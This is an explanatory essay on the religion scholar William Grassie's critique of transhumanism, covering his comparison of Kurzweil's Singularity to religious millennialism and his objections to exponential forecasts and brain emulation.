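# William Grassie on Transhumanism, Science and Religion

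## Who is William Grassie, and why did a scholar of religion take up transhumanism?

William Grassie is an American scholar of religion who founded the Metanexus Institute, an organisation that brings scientists, philosophers and theologians into conversation. He is also a critic of transhumanism, a movement whose members believe people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. In 2011 he and Gregory Hansell edited *H+/-: Transhumanism and Its Critics*, a collection in which advocates and opponents of transhumanism answer each other. In the closing chapter, Grassie compares the future that the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts with the new age that religious movements have long awaited, and disputes the science behind the forecast.

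### From disarmament to the study of religion

Grassie came to the study of religion through politics. He graduated in political science from Middlebury College in Vermont in 1979. He then worked for ten years on nuclear disarmament, citizen diplomacy, community organising and sustainability in Washington, Jerusalem, Philadelphia and West Berlin, according to *William Grassie*, a biographical note from the Helix Center, a New York discussion forum.

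According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor William Grassie*, he helped found the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which pressed the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons, and helped organise it in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. In 1982 he went to West Berlin, where he headed an American volunteer programme for more than a year. He later supported Quaker outreach in the Soviet Union and a sister-city link between Philadelphia and Leningrad. Grassie has made no known statement linking his doubts about technological promises to these years.

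Grassie's doctoral work helps explain his interest in transhumanism. He studied comparative religion and the philosophy of science at Temple University in Philadelphia, and finished in 1994 with a dissertation called *Reinventing Nature: Science Narratives as Myths for an Endangered Planet*. A "myth" here is a story from which people draw meaning, whether or not it is true. Metanexus, in its *History*, describes the dissertation as a study of how modern scientific narratives might serve in that way. Kurzweil's forecast is also a story, told in scientific terms, about where humanity came from and where it is going, so someone who has spent years asking this question about cosmology and evolution has an obvious reason to ask it about the forecast.

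After his doctorate, he stayed at Temple for five years as an assistant professor in its Intellectual Heritage Program, according to his biography at Edge, an online forum for scientists and other intellectuals. He also taught at Swarthmore College, the University of Pennsylvania and the Quaker study centre Pendle Hill. In 2007–2008 he taught comparative religion on a Fulbright fellowship in a department of Buddhist studies at the University of Peradeniya in Sri Lanka.

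### Metanexus and its question

Scholars in the academic field of science and religion study how scientific and religious accounts of the world bear on each other. They ask, for instance, whether evolution leaves room for purpose, or what brain research can explain about religious experience. Grassie became known in the field more as an organiser than as a theorist. In 1997 he started the Meta-List, a moderated email list on science and religion. In 1998 he founded the Philadelphia Center on Religion and Science, which took the name Metanexus Institute in 2000.

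The institute grew quickly. Its Local Societies Initiative supported largely self-run discussion groups at colleges and universities, and its annual conferences drew physicists, biologists, theologians and social scientists from dozens of countries. Grassie's biographers say it had partners at some 400 universities in 45 countries. Its subjects included evolution, bioethics, altruism, and capital and culture, and Metanexus reports that it added personhood and "human futures" from about 2008. As funding changed, the large programmes wound down, and from 2014 the board concentrated on keeping the website and its archive open.

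Metanexus traces all this to a question from Grassie's doctoral work about what happens when scientific understanding runs ahead of a society's cultural, ethical and spiritual frameworks. The institute wrote this history recently, while relaunching itself for a period in which it counts artificial intelligence among the forces that have "shifted the stakes", and institutions tend to describe their origins as tidier than they were. Still, the question fits the 1994 dissertation and explains his interest in transhumanism better than any other motive on record. If people could choose their own lifespan, mood and intelligence, they would need guidance that no existing moral or religious tradition had developed for such choices.

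Money also played a part. Metanexus' *Engaging Transhumanism* records that the institute gave Arizona State University a grant in 2006 to study transhumanism. The historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson led the project. *Volume of Criticism of H+ Published* (2012), a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, names the John Templeton Foundation as the source of the grant. The two accounts are consistent if Metanexus passed on Templeton money, and the introduction to *H+/-* describes the project as "funded through Metanexus". Grassie's institute was therefore supporting academic work on transhumanism, most of it critical, about five years before his own chapter appeared.

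Other scholars of religion were also interested in transhumanism. *Zygon*, the field's best-known journal, ran a symposium on it. Hughes contributed *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, writing as an advocate of transhumanism. Tirosh-Samuelson wrote about transhumanism as a "secularist faith", and Ronald Cole-Turner wrote about the Singularity and the Christian idea of the Rapture.

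### The terms, and the two poles of the debate

The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word "transhumanism" for a deliberate effort by humanity to "transcend itself" by fully developing human potential, which he also called evolutionary humanism. His meaning was looser than the usual one today. Present-day advocates claim a longer ancestry. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom traces its roots to Renaissance humanism and treats Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486) as a landmark.

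Grassie and Hansell open the introduction to their book, Metanexus' *Humans Plus or Minus*, by quoting a definition of transhumanism from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. His definition represents the favourable side of the debate. Bostrom says transhumanism grows out of secular humanism and the Enlightenment, and holds that people can improve current human nature through applied science and reason. The improvements he names are longer healthy lives, greater intellectual and physical capacities, and more control over one's moods and mental states. The editors add the sciences that transhumanists expect to deliver these gains, including genomics, neuroscience, robotics, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

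Most people already accept medicine that restores normal function. The dispute is over radical enhancement, which changes the body or mind far beyond healing, such as by greatly extending life or intelligence. A posthuman is a being whose capacities greatly exceed those of present humans. Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, describes the "transhuman" as a stage between human and posthuman, and says a key premise of transhumanism is that becoming posthuman is desirable. Grassie sometimes uses "posthuman" differently, to describe people as they already are. He told an audience at Yale in 2011, "We are already living in a post-human world," which could be mistaken for support for transhumanism if read in Sorgner's sense.

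Superintelligence is machine intelligence that far exceeds human intelligence across nearly all tasks. The Singularity is Kurzweil's name for a coming period of technological change so fast and far-reaching that it leaves human life "irreversibly transformed". Williams quotes this definition in *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil* and credits the mathematician John von Neumann with first applying the word to technology. In 2005 Kurzweil forecast that the Singularity would arrive by about 2045, and The New Republic's *The Prophet* reports that he held to this forecast in his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Some advocates also hope for mind uploading, the proposed copying of a person's mind from a brain to a computer.

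Transhumanism and the Singularity are easily confused, and the difference matters when judging Grassie's argument. Bostrom defines transhumanism mainly by what science could do for people and why that would be good, with no claim about when this will happen or how fast science will progress. Kurzweil predicts the Singularity for a specific year. Someone could think radical enhancement desirable but find Kurzweil's timetable absurd, or accept the timetable and dread it. Grassie's main chapter is aimed at Kurzweil, so even if it succeeded completely, it would not refute Bostrom's position.

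The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is one of transhumanism's strongest critics. In a two-page article for *Foreign Policy* in 2004, he called it the world's most dangerous idea. His chief worry was equality. He argued that people who differ greatly in talent and strength can claim the same rights because they share a human essence. If some people altered that essence, they might claim greater rights, and those left behind would have no shared basis for objecting. Fukuyama is a bioconservative, someone who opposes radical enhancement on religious or secular grounds. His argument is secular, while a religious believer might instead object that human nature is a gift from God and not ours to redesign.

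Bostrom treats human nature as raw material that reason can improve, while Fukuyama treats it as the foundation of political equality. Grassie and Hansell question both positions. In their introduction they write that the idea of a fixed human nature, from which people derive dignity and rights, "no longer applies" once science and markets are remaking the species. This removes Fukuyama's premise but offers Bostrom little support, because the editors then ask on what basis anyone can make moral judgements, and whether traditional religious or Enlightenment values are adequate for making them. They also ask whether transhumanist ideology is dangerous apart from the technology, whether the bioconservatives' ideology is dangerous too, and whether the promised technologies are realistic or "just another form of wishful thinking".

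### His writings on the subject

Grassie's work on transhumanism is small in volume, and most of it dates from 2011 and 2012. The main text is the closing chapter of *H+/-*. Szymański, in *Najgroźniejsza idea na świecie?*, a Polish review whose title turns Fukuyama's charge into a question, gives the chapter's full name: "Millennialism at the Singularity: Reflections on Metaphors, Meanings, and the Limits of Ray Kurzweil's Exponential Logic". Millennialism is the expectation that a new age will soon replace the present order and end its suffering. The title promises both halves of his case, a religious comparison and a scientific objection. (The book's date varies: Grassie's author page at HuffPost has 2010, but Szymański and other reviewers give 2011.)

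On 28 September 2011, Grassie spoke to about 20 people at Yale at the invitation of the university's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. Yale Daily News' *Grassie talks transhumanism* (2011) is a short but useful record of him speaking to a general audience. He told them that nobody can foresee the evolutionary future, for three reasons: human evolution is unpredictable, technological knowledge has limits, and people are already "post-human". Because the student reporter condensed the talk into a few hundred words, the report is better evidence of his conclusions than of his reasoning.

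Grassie's next publication, like the Yale talk, was about whether transhumanism is plausible. It was a chapter titled "Is transhumanism scientifically plausible? Posthuman predictions and the human predicament", in *Building better humans?* (Tirosh-Samuelson and Mossman, 2012), a collection from the Arizona State project. IEET listed the chapter among the "anti-H+ essays" ("H+" is shorthand for transhumanism). The label fits the project's general outlook, but it comes from an opponent and gives little information about what Grassie wrote.

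He returned to the theme on 10 March 2018 in the Helix Center's public discussion *Transhumanist Predictions and the Human Predicament* (2018). The title nearly repeats the subtitle of his 2012 chapter, which suggests he helped frame the event. Tirosh-Samuelson also took part, as did the molecular biologist Lee Silver, the bioethicist Stephen Post and Francesca Rossi, who leads work on AI ethics at IBM.

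Two of his other books give the background to these pieces. In *The New Sciences of Religion* (2010), he examines religion using evolutionary theory, neuroscience and economics, and asks what survives of it after that examination. *Applied Big History* (2018) draws lessons for business and investment from Big History, which tells the story of the universe, life and humanity as one continuous narrative. Like his writing on Kurzweil, it discusses the chemistry of a single cell, the difference between complicated and complex systems, and the limits of forecasting. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews admired his caution about predicting complex systems but doubted that an investor needs a lesson in photosynthesis.

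An excerpt from that book is the closest he has come in print to discussing machine minds. *The Great Matrix of All Beings* (Grassie, 2018) arranges nature along ten scales, including size, time and consciousness. One scale measures how much energy flows through each gram of a thing. Grassie uses figures from the astronomer Eric Chaisson, which put the flow through a complex cell at 500 times the sun's and through a human brain at about 75,000 times. The figure for people is some 250,000 times if it includes all the energy their civilisation uses. Grassie calls this growth exponential and extends it to technology, even though he is a critic of "exponential logic". He cautions that every complex system works only within a limited range of energy flows, and above that range it will "crash and burn".

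He is more guarded about minds. He writes that counting nerve cells does not measure a mind, because human minds also need bodies, metabolism and a rich social and natural environment. He hopes that science may one day find a measure of consciousness that could compare "smart phones with smart people", but he does not predict the result. His known statements on transhumanism and machines end in 2018, before today's AI systems.

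## Why does Grassie read the Singularity as a religious hope?

In "Millennialism at the Singularity", Grassie writes about singularitarians, the transhumanists who expect Kurzweil's Singularity and place their hopes in it. According to Žáčková, who reviewed *H+/-* for the Czech journal *Teorie vědy*, Grassie regards singularitarianism as essentially a religious movement because its members await a new age in which technology will extend life almost to the point of immortality. She adds that he doubts both the ideology and the engineering.

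Religious movements have awaited a new age like the Singularity for centuries, and Grassie concludes that singularitarianism is religious too. The comparison alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because a hope can resemble a religious one without being religious.

### What millennialism means

The word "millennialism" comes from the Book of Revelation, in which Christ reigns for a thousand years before the last judgement. Historians now use it much more widely. A Social Science Research Council essay that applies the idea to artificial intelligence takes its definition from Frederic Baumgartner's *Longing for the End* (1999), which describes millennialism as belief in "the coming of a fundamental transformation of society". That description does not refer to God, so millennialists can also include people who expect machines or a revolution to transform society.

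Singularitarians easily fit the definition, but it is loose enough to include atheists, so fitting it does not by itself show that an atheist is religious. "Millennial" is therefore a safer word than "religious" for Kurzweil's forecast.

Millennialists also expect suffering to end. According to Szymański, Grassie separately objects that Kurzweil is too optimistic, and cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who expects the Singularity to combine good with bad. Such a future would be a great change, but not the end of suffering that millennialists expect.

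### Kurzweil's forecast and the Rapture

Žáčková credits Grassie with two parallels between the Singularity and religious expectation, the new age and near-immortality. She does not mention the Rapture, when many American evangelicals believe Christ will carry living believers up from the earth before the final troubles of history. Other writers go further and compare the Singularity to the Rapture.

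In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, Cole-Turner compares Kurzweil to popular Christian authors such as Hal Lindsey, who described the coming events in detail and expected them within a generation. Kurzweil is just as definite about 2045. But Lindsey based his prediction on biblical prophecy, while Kurzweil bases his on the growth of computing power, which other people can measure and dispute.

The promised body is also similar. In Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, the dead rise with bodies that can no longer decay. In *God in the Machine*, O'Gieblyn (2017), a former Bible-school student, describes Kurzweil's transhumanist future, in which bodies become immune to disease and ageing, people upload their minds, and technology turns the earth into a paradise.

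Kurzweil comes closest to the language of resurrection when he talks about his father and himself. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter about his ideas, he thinks he can bring back a version of his dead father. In case he dies before 2029, he also plans to leave instructions for post-Singularity robots to sort through his belongings, scan his frozen corpse and restore a version of him. He admits that dying that early "would be a setback", and a Christian might say much the same of dying before the Second Coming.

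The Rapture also divides people who are ready from people who are not. Kurzweil similarly expects the great gains in lifespan to reach "diligent" people first, starting in 2029. But Christians prepare by believing, while Kurzweil's diligence presumably concerns health, so an unbeliever with good habits and a good doctor could benefit as much as anyone.

Smith (2011), a lawyer who advises the Center for Bioethics and Culture, lists several of these parallels and asks whether the Singularity is "merely a materialist version of the Rapture". His claim that both beliefs rest on faith is weak, because he follows the Letter to the Hebrews in defining faith as hope for things not yet seen, and that definition would also cover weather forecasts. The defeat of death is a much stronger parallel, because hardly anyone outside religion has promised it.

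### How other scholars classify transhumanism

Tirosh-Samuelson holds a view close to Grassie's. She calls transhumanism a "secularist faith", meaning that transhumanists turn religious goals into secular ones and give technology a religious importance. In her essay for Metanexus, she describes transhumanism as a cluster of scenarios in which science and technology relieve human misery and "usher in a new age". Her claim covers the whole movement, while Grassie's covers only singularitarians. This makes hers harder to defend, because someone can want a drug that improves memory without waiting for a new age.

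Both of them are critics, but Hughes, an advocate of transhumanism, also connects it to religion. He describes it as a modern expression of ancient wishes to transform human life. Before the Enlightenment, he says, people expressed those wishes only through religious millennialism, magical medicine and spiritual practices.

In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Hughes also admits that this inheritance causes problems. Christians had believed that history must end in the Kingdom of Heaven, and Enlightenment thinkers turned that belief into a certainty that humanity would keep improving itself. Science does not support that certainty. He thinks transhumanists are therefore torn between faith in "utopian Singularities" and the knowledge that new technologies may bring as many risks as benefits. Hughes is himself a transhumanist, but his criticism is quite close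 to Grassie's.

Some scholars now study transhumanism with the tools they use for new religions. AI and Faith's *“New” New Religious Movements* summarises a forthcoming book in which Calvin Mercer and Tracy Trothen take this approach. Whether transhumanism counts as a religion depends on the definition. The philosopher and psychologist William James, in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), defined religion as the feelings, acts and experiences of individuals in relation to whatever they consider divine. On his definition, a researcher would have to go beyond Kurzweil's forecast and ask singularitarians how they feel about superintelligence. Some might revere it, while others might be merely curious. Grassie classifies the movement by what its members expect, so their feelings matter much less on his approach.

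### Ihde and More on paradise

The contributors to *H+/-* argued about the same comparison. Don Ihde, a philosopher of technology, wrote one of the critical essays, Metanexus' *H-: Of Which Human Are We Post?*. He borrows the idea of "idols" from Francis Bacon, who warned in 1620 against four such sources of false thinking. Ihde's first idol is paradise. He argues that the desires behind transhumanism are ancient and that people imagine fulfilling them in ways their surroundings suggest, so people who live among machines dream of devices, much as people who lived among animals dreamed of changing into dragons or spiders.

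Ihde calls this magical thinking, where "magic" means power without trade-offs. Real technologies always have trade-offs. Steroids build muscle but raise the risk of heart problems. Promoters of nuclear power once promised almost free electricity but left out the cost of safety systems and of storing waste for hundreds of thousands of years.

Max More, who says he coined the modern sense of "transhumanism", replies in Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism* that hardly any transhumanist holds the views Ihde attacks. He says that paradise and perfection are religious ideas, whereas transhumanists want continual improvement. He invented the word "extropia" for a goal that people can approach forever but never reach. He also points to the many transhumanist writings on runaway nanotechnology, dangerous AI and human extinction.

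That literature is More's best evidence, since people who believed in technology without drawbacks would have had no reason to write it. His argument about magic is weaker. He argues that only a technology that ignores the laws of physics deserves to be called a fantasy, but Ihde was complaining about neglected drawbacks, which promoters can overlook even when a device obeys every law of physics.

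More then concedes that some singularitarians "may be more prone to a kind of magical thinking", because they expect superintelligence to transform the world almost instantly. He adds that even they are well aware of its dangers. Since Grassie is writing about singularitarians, More can be right about transhumanists in general without much weakening Grassie's thesis.

(More also once suggested that transhumanists consider replacing the Christian calendar with one that starts in 1620, the year of Bacon's book. A critic looking for signs of religion could make something of this. The French revolutionaries introduced a new calendar too, however, and they were trying to loosen the hold of the Church.)

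### Peters and Blackford on human perfection

The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters uses the Christian account of how people become perfect to criticise the transhumanist one. He distinguishes *futurum*, a future that grows out of the present, from *adventus*, a future that only God can bring about. Peters argues that because transhumanists rely on the present to produce the future they want, they must believe in progress, and that this belief is naive about human selfishness. As Szymański summarises the essay, people pursue their own ends by any means available, so enhancement could easily become a tool of tyranny, with posthumans ruling over humans.

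Peters does not oppose novelty. He quotes God's promise in Revelation to make all things new, and he rejects the idea that religion must hold technology back. He disputes how much technology can change a person. In a later article, he says transhumanists assume that greater intelligence can redeem people, when only love can transform them. On this view, greater intelligence and a longer life would not by themselves make someone a better person.

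Russell Blackford, a philosopher and outspoken atheist, replies in Metanexus' *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*. He accepts that transhumanists expect the future to arise from natural causes, but denies that this commits them to a doctrine of progress. Someone can expect people to develop powerful enhancements and still fear dreadful results. Blackford grants that people will typically use new technologies for selfish purposes and sometimes for malicious ones, but he thinks this is too obvious for transhumanists to have missed.

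Blackford also disputes the theology. Peters had cited computer viruses as evidence that humanity has a destructive streak, and Blackford answers that most computer users do not write them. He does not consider ordinary self-interest a sin, provided that people pursue it within fair limits. He thinks Peters's advice to be careful is sound, but that it can stand "without any theological scaffolding".

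According to Szymański, Blackford says that transhumanists rely on forecasts that the facts support. Blackford's own essay is more cautious, since he lists the unreliability of technological predictions among the truths that everyone should accept. He defends the wish to enhance people but not Kurzweil's timetable, and he says that Kurzweil's ideas do not represent the movement as a whole.

Blackford has the stronger argument about progress, because people can want enhancement without believing that history always improves. His answer on malice is weaker. Destructive people may be a small minority, as he says, but one virus writer can damage millions of computers, and a more powerful technology could let a few people do much worse.

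Blackford's and Peters's views were never very far apart. In a comment for IEET, Blackford called Peters's article the best of the six critical pieces he was answering, and said Peters could have made similar claims on purely secular grounds. Peters (2020) now describes himself as a "transhumanist sympathizer", though he still warns that human sin may turn technology to destruction long before any utopia arrives.

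### Does a religious shape count against a forecast?

Even if Grassie's comparison is right in every detail, it does not show that Kurzweil is wrong. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Ihde's example of flight illustrates the problem, although he uses it for another purpose. People dreamed of flying and told stories about flying carpets for thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the age of the dream was no evidence against the aeroplane. Blackford writes of divine intervention that "the mere antiquity of the idea does not discredit it", and the same is true of Kurzweil's ideas.

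The label also fits forecasts that contradict each other. The Social Science Research Council essay places "AI doomers", who expect AI to bring catastrophe, in the same apocalyptic tradition. If Kurzweil and the doomers both sound like prophets, the resemblance cannot help anyone choose between their forecasts.

The comparison explains why the Singularity appeals to people, which is of some use in judging it. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* asks readers to remember how long people have wished to escape death when they consider what singularitarians believe. This is sound advice, because if many people would believe in a coming end to death whether or not the evidence was good, we can learn little about the evidence from how many believe or how confident they are. The data have to be judged separately, since the accuracy of a chart of computing power doesn't depend on what its author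 hopes for.

Past predictions offer a rougher guide. The Social Science Research Council essay mentions a list of more than 200 public announcements that the end of the world was near. Judged by that record, Kurzweil's date would have almost no chance of being right. But he could equally be grouped with technology forecasters, whose record is better. Ihde cites a survey of some 1,500 technological predictions from 1890 to 1940, of which less than a third worked out. He considers that worse than tossing a coin but, as More points out, a coin can land only two ways while a technology can develop in countless ways, so random guesses would do far worse than the forecasters did. Kurzweil's chances therefore look very different depending on which group he is placed in, and comparing him to religious figures can't settle that, because his methods are closer to the forecasters' even though his promise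 of near-immortality is closer to the prophets'.

Grassie's comparison is most useful as a reason to check the judgement calls in a forecast for wishful thinking. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 81 in 2029, the year from which he expects the decisive gains in lifespan. A thirty-year delay would be a small error in the history of technology, but he would probably not live to see the result. Any forecast like his involves judgement calls, such as how much computing power equals a brain and how quickly medicine follows advances in computing. A sceptic can check whether each one moves the date closer or further away. If nearly all of them bring it closer, wishful thinking has probably influenced the forecast.

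## Do Grassie's objections to Kurzweil's forecasts hold up?

Kurzweil supports his forecast with data and an argument, and Grassie disputes both. Grassie's objections about what computers can do look weaker today than they did in 2011. His main objection, about living cells, is still strong against Kurzweil's promises for human bodies and minds.

### Kurzweil's argument from exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, such as by doubling each year. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that technology grows this way and that people fail to notice because any short stretch of the curve looks like a straight line. He tells of an inventor who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Halfway across the board, the inventor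 has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. By the last square, the total is 18 million trillion and the emperor is bankrupt. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings of computer performance between the Second World War and 2001, which put the world at the middle of the board.

His evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, showing how much speed $1,000 bought at different dates. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil explains this by feedback. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, and success attracts more money, so the doubling time itself shrinks. He also thinks that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade, and calculates that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. (Doubling once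 a decade would give only about 14,800 years. His figure is higher because he expects the doublings to speed up.)

To get from computing power to minds, Kurzweil adds estimates about the brain. In *So what is the singularity?*, he says a machine would need about 10 quadrillion calculations per second to do the work of all the brain's regions. In remarks published as *Kurzweil, Ray*, he expects software models of all those regions by the late 2020s, and $1,000 computers a thousand times more powerful than a brain by 2029. According to his publisher, Penguin, he now expects AI to pass human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent in the 2030s, and people to connect their brains to it and become a million times more intelligent by 2045.

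### Does more computing power bring more answers?

Szymański lists five objections that Grassie raises before his main one. The simplest is that computing power does not guarantee solutions to problems. Others made the same point at the time. HuffPost cites William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation, who complained that computers had grown exponentially faster without producing exponentially better results. The article adds that fitting more memory into a chip or making DNA sequencing cheaper is far easier than writing software that simulates human thought or finding treatments that greatly improve patients' health.

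Grassie also doubts that computing power can grow without limit, because a system that takes in more data needs more time and power to process it. How much this matters depends on the problem. Suppose an engineer wants the best setting for a row of on/off switches and tries every combination. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations and eleven have 2,048, so a computer that is twice as fast can handle only one more switch in the same time. Thirty years of yearly doubling would add thirty switches. On problems like this, exponential growth in computing speed brings only slow, steady progress until someone finds a better method.

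Predicting how a protein folds is a problem of this kind. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and it has too many possible shapes for any computer to try them all. AlphaFold, a program that Alphabet's DeepMind division created in 2018, predicts the shape after being trained on proteins whose shapes biologists had already measured. The New Republic reports that a 2024 version also models DNA and RNA. AlphaFold needed fast computers, but faster computers alone would not have produced it.

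Grassie is therefore right that computing power does not guarantee solutions. But Kurzweil's argument requires only that it make solutions more likely, as it clearly did with proteins. Protein folding was an unusually favourable case, though, because researchers could test the predictions against shapes already measured in the laboratory. A treatment for ageing would take far longer to test, so AlphaFold's success is weaker evidence for Kurzweil's medical forecasts.

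Grassie is right about the growing cost of data, a problem AI researchers know well. Their "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing, normally imply that each further gain takes more of both than the last. But if computing keeps getting cheaper, as Kurzweil's chart suggests, developers can keep paying that cost. The objection is therefore a reason to expect that progress will be slower than the chart alone implies, not that it will stop.

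### Programmers and the untidy world

Grassie's complaint about software was fair when he made it. Computers got faster every year, but people did not get better at writing programs or using them. Kurzweil had already answered this objection in 2005. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reproduces the list of criticisms he addressed then, which includes a software bottleneck, flattening growth, and our ignorance of the brain.

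AI has since improved without programmers getting much better, because today's models learn from examples instead of following rules that people write. The models also write programs themselves, so software can now improve without better programmers.

More code does not always mean more useful software, though. A firm can produce code faster than its staff can check it or its customers can learn to use the software. Grassie was talking about how well people use software as well as how well they write it, and he still has a point about use.

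He also objects that computers work logically while the world does not, so a simulation is only a model and never a perfect copy of reality. The first claim is weak because a program that follows strict rules can still handle disorderly material. Language models, for example, handle slang, spelling mistakes and contradictions every day. The second claim depends on what the computer is simulating. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a computer's proof of a theorem can be as valid as a person's. Kurzweil's forecast of machine intelligence only requires machines to produce the same results as thinking.

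Mind uploading requires much more, because the copy would have to be conscious and perhaps also be the same person. According to The New Republic, Kurzweil assumes that computation produces the conscious self, which he compares to a picture file that looks the same on any disk. A reader who rejects that assumption could accept all his charts and still think an upload is only a model of someone who has died.

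### Does the growth have to stop?

Just before turning to the cell, Grassie objects that nothing grows forever. He says living things and economies all reach limits and technology will too, for example in how much energy people can produce. He told his Yale audience the same thing about the exponential growth of the past century.

An invented example shows how strong this objection is. Two technologies start at 1 and at first double every year. One keeps doubling and reaches 2^t after *t* years. The other follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped path that flattens as it nears a ceiling, in this case 1,000. Its formula is x(t) = 1000/(1 + 999·2^(−t)).

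| Year | Unlimited doubling | Logistic curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

At year 5 the two curves differ by about 3%, which is less than the error in many measurements of technology, so someone with only those five years of data could not tell which curve the technology was on. By year 15, one is about 34 times as large as the other. Grassie is right, then, that a chart of past doublings cannot show that the doubling will continue.

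However, the same chart cannot show that the ceiling is close. If the ceiling were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the curve would flatten about ten years later, which might give machines enough time to overtake people first. Kurzweil's forecast depends on growth lasting long enough, and Grassie's general point about limits does not establish how long it will last. Grassie and Hansell were more careful in their introduction for Metanexus, where they wrote only that *if* change continues and accelerates, humans will soon be "a much-transformed species".

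In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that Kurzweil knows every exponential is really an S-curve or something like it, but still expects current trends to continue until they reach fundamental physical limits. Aaronson is much less confident that they will. Kurzweil expects the trends to continue because, he argues, engineers switch to a new method when the old one reaches its limits. He counts five such methods in computing, from the mechanical devices of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits, and in 2001 he predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 but computing would keep growing. A series of S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens, can look like one long exponential. But the next method has to arrive in time, and earlier successes do not guarantee that it will.

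Philosophers still argue about the same gap. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad says that the idea of self-improving machines quickly becoming far more intelligent than people rests on growth assumptions that lack enough support. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote, replies to such sceptics by discussing the progress that could follow once AI systems contribute to AI research. This bears on another limit that Grassie mentioned at Yale, the speed of human thought, which would no longer set the pace of research if machines did it. Kurzweil agrees that unenhanced humans could not keep up, but asks what a thousand scientists could do if each were a thousand times faster and more intelligent.

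Faster research would not by itself supply the energy that Grassie mentions. The New Republic's review of Kurzweil's latest book objects that the last stretch before the Singularity will require building, within a decade or so, large-scale power technologies that do not yet exist. Kurzweil expects very cheap energy, mostly from solar cells and eventually from fusion, and computers made of living tissue that use much less of it. The Swiss start-up FinalSpark already sells access to tiny balls of human brain tissue that compute with a fraction of the energy of ordinary machines, but this first commercial service is far from the scale a civilisation would need. Energy may not limit progress permanently, but it could easily delay it beyond Kurzweil's dates, because his answer depends on several inventions all arriving on time.

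### Can anyone forecast evolution?

In his Yale talk, Grassie called human evolution unpredictable because the pressures behind it range from climate change to the global economy, and nobody can control them all. Yale Daily News reports this as an argument about transhumanism in general, but it is not very convincing as one, because a person can take a drug to improve memory without waiting for natural selection or controlling the climate.

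It works better against Kurzweil, who calls technology a continuation of biological evolution and says that every evolutionary process speeds up exponentially. His evidence from biology is a series of milestones. The first steps took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. But people know recent events in more detail than ancient ones and care more about those that led to humans, so their milestones would cluster near the present even if evolution had kept a steady pace.

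Grassie told the Yale audience that it is impossible to predict whether machines will replace us soon. That is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's date of 2045, but not to expect a later one.

### The living cell

Grassie's main objection is that Kurzweil underestimates how complex living things are. In Szymański's summary, the human body has about ten trillion cells, each containing some 20,000 different proteins and 23 pairs of chromosomes. (Szymański's Polish word for the number of cells means a million times more, probably because he mistranslated the English "trillion". He also gives a figure of 70,000 genes, more than three times the usual count of protein-coding genes. The argument does not depend on either number.) Grassie grants that advanced computers can simulate 100 billion neurons, roughly the number in a brain, but says that a brain is more than its neurons because it also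 produces intelligence and creativity. He concludes that it is almost impossible to build a copy that can function like a biological human.

At Yale, Grassie called it a mistake to think of cells as machines and said that computers may never fully model their behaviour. This also casts doubt on Kurzweil's estimate that the brain performs 10 quadrillion calculations per second. If what happens inside each neuron matters to thought, a machine that treats neurons as simple switches would leave out most of the processing involved.

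Kurzweil's reply, quoted in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, is that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome, which takes up only about 50 million bytes when compressed. The argument is weak because short instructions can have complex results. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can work out every game from them. The genome also does nothing unless a living cell reads it, and Grassie says the cell is too complex to model.

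Kurzweil's other reply is better. He told readers in 2024 that a digital brain need not include every protein molecule, as long as it preserves the way the brain arranges information. An engineer can likewise copy what a clock does without copying its brass. But nobody yet knows which details of a brain can be left out, and Kurzweil himself says that finding out what level of emulation is enough will be a major research project of the next two decades. If an emulation turns out to need details from deep inside the cell, Grassie will have been right about uploading.

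None of this counts against machine intelligence that doesn't copy the brain. The neural networks behind today's AI borrow the loose idea that intelligence can come from many simple connected units. They leave out the proteins, chromosomes and genes, and a language model can write a working program without simulating any cells. Kurzweil had expected software models of the brain's regions to lead the way to machine intelligence. Grassie had good reason to doubt that these models would be ready in time, but AI developers turned out not to need them.

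Kurzweil's medical forecast also depends on understanding the cell. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he believes that anyone alive in 2029 will still be alive in 2529. Doctors would have to repair ageing cells for centuries to achieve this, and even a computer that can reason brilliantly about a cell needs facts about it. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* says that more than a hundred scientists are working on models that could accurately simulate living organisms, but that computation alone will not produce a virtual cell, because biologists must first learn much more from real experiments. Superintelligent machines might design better experiments and run many at once, but the cells would still take time to grow, and testing whether a treatment adds fifty years to a human life might take fifty years.

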